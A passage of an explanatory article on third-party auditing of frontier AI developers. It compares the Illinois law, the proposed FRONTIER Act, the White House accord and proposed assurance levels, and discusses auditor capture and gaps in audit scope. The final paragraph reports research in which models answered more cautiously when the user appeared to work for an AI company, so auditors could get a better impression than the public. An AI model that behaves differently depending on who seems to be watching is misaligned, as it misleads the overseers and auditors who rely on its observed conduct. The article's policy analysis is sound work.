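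The Illinois access clause doesn't mention staff or systems, so a developer could argue that an interview isn't a "material". But the auditor has to assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff in charge have enough authority, which would be hard without talking to them.

Both laws tie access to the question the auditor has to answer, so even a generous access clause guarantees little access if the audit has a narrow purpose. Suppose a developer promises to give every new model 500 questions about biological weapons and to add safeguards if it answers more than 50 correctly. To check this, an auditor needs the test results, the release date and evidence of the safeguards. The developer could reasonably refuse to show the model's activations. If the auditor instead had to decide whether the model could help someone build a weapon, the same clause might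 justify fine-tuning the model, reading its activations and searching its training data.

### Keeping a promise and being safe

The developer in this example would also pass if it had set its limit at 400 correct answers instead of 50. The auditor would compare the developer's conduct with its promise, and the developer would have kept that promise.

Illinois requires each large developer to publish a framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. The developer defines its own thresholds for dangerous abilities and can change the framework if it publishes any important change with a justification within 30 days. An auditor can give a yes or no on many of the framework's promises because the developer has written them down beforehand.

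This arrangement can reward vagueness, because a promise to "take appropriate steps" is much harder to break than a promise to run a test within 14 days. The FRONTIER Act would reduce this problem by having a new official in the Commerce Department set minimum requirements for frameworks and review them every year.

Even a compliance audit involves some judgment. The Illinois auditor has to decide whether the developer "substantially" complied, explain any important deviations and recommend improvements.

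The Illinois act may require auditors to examine a company's claims about catastrophic risk, because the audit covers the whole section on frameworks, which also forbids materially false or misleading statements about that risk. If a company states that its model can't help make a biological weapon, the auditor may have to consider whether this is true. The act excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, so the auditor might need to examine only the company's grounds for the claim. That would still require much more evidence than checking whether a test took place. The FRONTIER Act's compliance audit is narrower because it covers only the developer's own framework. How thoroughly Illinois auditors will examine such claims won't be clear until the first audits.

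### Weighing benefits against a catastrophe

The FRONTIER Act would add an audit of whether the largest companies' precautions are good enough. This requirement would apply to developers that, over the previous three years, had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. Each would have to hire a licensed "independent verification organisation" (IVO) to assess it continuously. The IVO would also assess risks from the company's internal use of its models.

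The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model contributes, in a single incident, to death or serious injury for more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. The IVO has to judge whether the company has reduced this risk enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh it. In simplified form, the model passes if

expected benefits > probability of catastrophe × size of the loss.

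Suppose a model's benefits are worth $50 billion and a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. If the model passes when its benefits exceed the expected loss, the probability of catastrophe must be below 5%. An IVO that estimates 2% would calculate an expected loss of $20 billion and pass the model, while one that estimates 8% would calculate $80 billion and fail it. Both could have the same evidence, since nobody can measure this probability the way an inspector counts neutrons. The rule also allows a model with twice the benefits to have twice the expected loss.

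The bill attaches definite deadlines to this judgment. The IVO must report at least every six months. If it decides that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds, it has seven days to send a new report. If it finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it has 72 hours to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary, who could suspend or restrict the model. A developer must state how it will respond to each report. The section on IVOs sets no fine for rejecting their recommendations, although later regulations could require corrective action.

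It also provides some protection against access disputes like the one Apollo had with OpenAI. A developer that withheld access could face a fine of up to $1 million a day, and the IVO would have to describe any important limits in its report. The government could ask for the unredacted report and the evidence behind it, whereas Illinois officials have a right only to a copy with the developer's permitted redactions.

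Licensing may be the weakest part of the bill. Before licensing an IVO, the government must find that every element of its plan is adequate to ensure that the models it assesses reach the acceptable level. Auditors miss faults planted by researchers so often that an honest official might struggle to make this finding for any applicant. The duty to hire an IVO starts only a year after the government licenses the first one with room for a client, so the duty would never start if nobody qualified. An official who wanted the system to work might therefore treat the finding as a formality.

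The government could revoke an IVO's licence if a model it had verified fell short and the IVO hadn't warned of the problem. But the bill would protect IVOs from lawsuits over catastrophes unless their wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. This might persuade more firms to do the work, but it would also remove one reason to be careful. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, by the Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for AI laws, compares AI auditors with accounting firms and points out that one fraud can destroy such a firm, as it did Arthur Andersen. The bill's protection from lawsuits would leave an IVO with less to lose.

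The bill's prospects are uncertain. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists six sponsors from both parties, who introduced it on July 23, but Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that President Trump still opposed federal legislation in September. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says the bill would bar states from imposing their own audit duties on developers for catastrophic risks, and names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets.

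### Hiring the auditor before writing the standard

The White House chose a voluntary accord instead. Trump signed it on September 29 with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to set up internal controls, bring in an "independent external auditor" to assess whether the controls work, and have a board committee evaluate the auditor's reports, as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball notes that the White House announced no way to enforce it.

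The accord had no dates until December, when the White House published the deadlines listed in Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By December 31, each company is to hire its auditor and announce a timeline for technical safety controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027, and there is no deadline for finishing the audit. The companies will therefore choose their auditors before they have to finish writing the standards, and they could meet the hiring deadline by signing a contract.

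Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. She wants minimum qualifications, published methods and outside review of the auditors' work. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, so stricter qualifications could bring it business and keep out competitors, but her point about the missing definitions is still good.

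Some states are adopting or studying rules for AI auditors. The Transparency Coalition describes two California measures enacted in 2026. One has a state agency convene working groups on standards for auditors, and the other creates a register of auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering AI audits. Virginia has told a legislative commission to study licensing. The coalition isn't a neutral observer, since it advised on the wording of the Illinois law and spoke at hearings for the California ones.

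### Grading the audit instead of the model

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues propose a system that doesn't depend on a single pass mark. Its four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) indicate how much confidence to place in an audit's conclusions.

| Level | Access and reliance on the company | What the audit can support | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information from the company | Conclusions mainly about a particular system | The best of current practice |
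| AAL-2 | More non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements | A broader view of risks across the company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions, and a wider range of systems and internal processes | Firmer conclusions about the company as a whole | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to test for deception by the company | Confidence that the company hasn't deceived the auditor about anything important | Not yet feasible |

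The evidence can include the model's internals, its training, the company's use of computing power, governance records and staff interviews. Auditors should get more of it for broader and higher-level audits. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to choose their own measures and widen the investigation when they find something unexpected. An audit's findings would lapse automatically once the conditions behind them changed, for example when the developer released a new version.

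AAL-4 deals with an owner who actively tries to cheat, the problem the neutron protocol was designed to solve. Nobody can yet provide that level of confidence for AI companies.

A law could require an audit at AAL-2 without defining a safe model. A regulator could then check whether the auditor had received the required access, which is close to a yes-or-no question, and leave the judgment about the model to the auditor. Illinois instead requires only that the audit follow generally accepted standards and best practices, but Krywko reports that no standard exists for what a rigorous AI audit involves.

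The levels could also mislead people. They measure the strength of the evidence, so a thorough AAL-2 audit might find that a model is dangerous when a shallow AAL-1 audit would clear it. Customers who saw only "AAL-2" in an advertisement might take it for a safety rating. Some of the paper's contributors also have an interest in deeper audits, because they work for organisations that assess AI companies, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce.

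### Why lawmakers like a definite rule

Under a pass/fail rule, a company knows in advance what it has to do. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who introduced the FRONTIER Act, promises developers "clear rules of the road" in a statement on Capitol Releases. The bill's compliance audit fits that description better than its test of whether benefits outweigh catastrophic risks.

Definite rules are also easier to enforce. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer that published its audit report ten days late could owe up to $10 million, and a court would only have to check the date. If the government accused the same developer of inadequate precautions, the two sides could spend years arguing about the probability of a catastrophe.

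A common rule also lets people compare companies. If every developer had to run the same test and meet the same limit, a customer could see which ones had passed. Audits against frameworks that companies write themselves don't allow this comparison, because two companies can both comply even if one has promised far more than the other.

The strongest argument for pass/fail rules may be that they leave an auditor less room to please the client. Both the Illinois law and the FRONTIER Act forbid payments that depend on the result, but the developer still chooses and pays the auditor. Suppose each of five firms has a 30% chance of judging a borderline model acceptable, independently of the others. A developer that could privately consult all five would have an 83% chance (1 − 0.7⁵) of finding at least one that approved. If the question were instead whether a certain test took place before release,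 all five should give the same answer. Brundage and colleagues want standard contracts that prevent this shopping around.

Friendship can also bias an auditor's judgment. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that having auditors work alongside a company's employees was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". A fixed rule can't prevent this, but it makes a lenient decision easier for others to spot.

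AI companies backed the Illinois bill, which passed the state House by 110 votes to 0, according to Governing's *Illinois Moves to Become the First State to Mandate AI Safety Audits* (2026). Industry trade groups opposed it, da Costa writes in *America's Toughest AI Safety Law Just Passed in Illinois*. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI has endorsed the rules that California, New York and Illinois largely share as the basis for a de facto national standard.

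Companies have commercial reasons to like this model. One set of rules costs less to follow than several, and a developer takes less risk when an auditor checks it against promises it wrote itself. The law is still useful because an outsider with a right to unredacted documents can catch a company that breaks those promises, which California's disclosure rules alone don't guarantee.

### How a company can pass without being safe

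A 2021 New York City law requires audits of AI software that helps employers choose whom to hire. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) reports that the law's scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. The center, a digital-rights non-profit, warns that a badly designed audit system could "do more to protect AI companies than people". A company that caused harm could point to its clean audit report, even if the auditor had never examined the harmful part of the system.

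The thresholds that decide who needs an audit can have the same weakness. Both the Illinois law and the FRONTIER Act apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The number is easy to check, but a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations would fall outside both, however dangerous it was. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise this threshold but not lower it, although better algorithms tend to make models from smaller training runs more powerful.

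Audits can also be too infrequent. If a developer releases a new model every two months, a yearly audit covers six models, some of which may have been in public use for most of a year before the auditor's report appears. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. The FRONTIER Act would require IVOs to correct outdated findings promptly, but its compliance audits would be yearly, like those in Illinois.

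Good access doesn't guarantee that the auditor sees a model's ordinary behaviour either. Krywko describes research by Transluce in which models behaved differently depending on who the user appeared to be. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work for an AI company. An auditor who tests a model from an employee's account could therefore get a better impression of it than the public would. A law that guarantees access to that account doesn't ensure that the auditor will know to try others.
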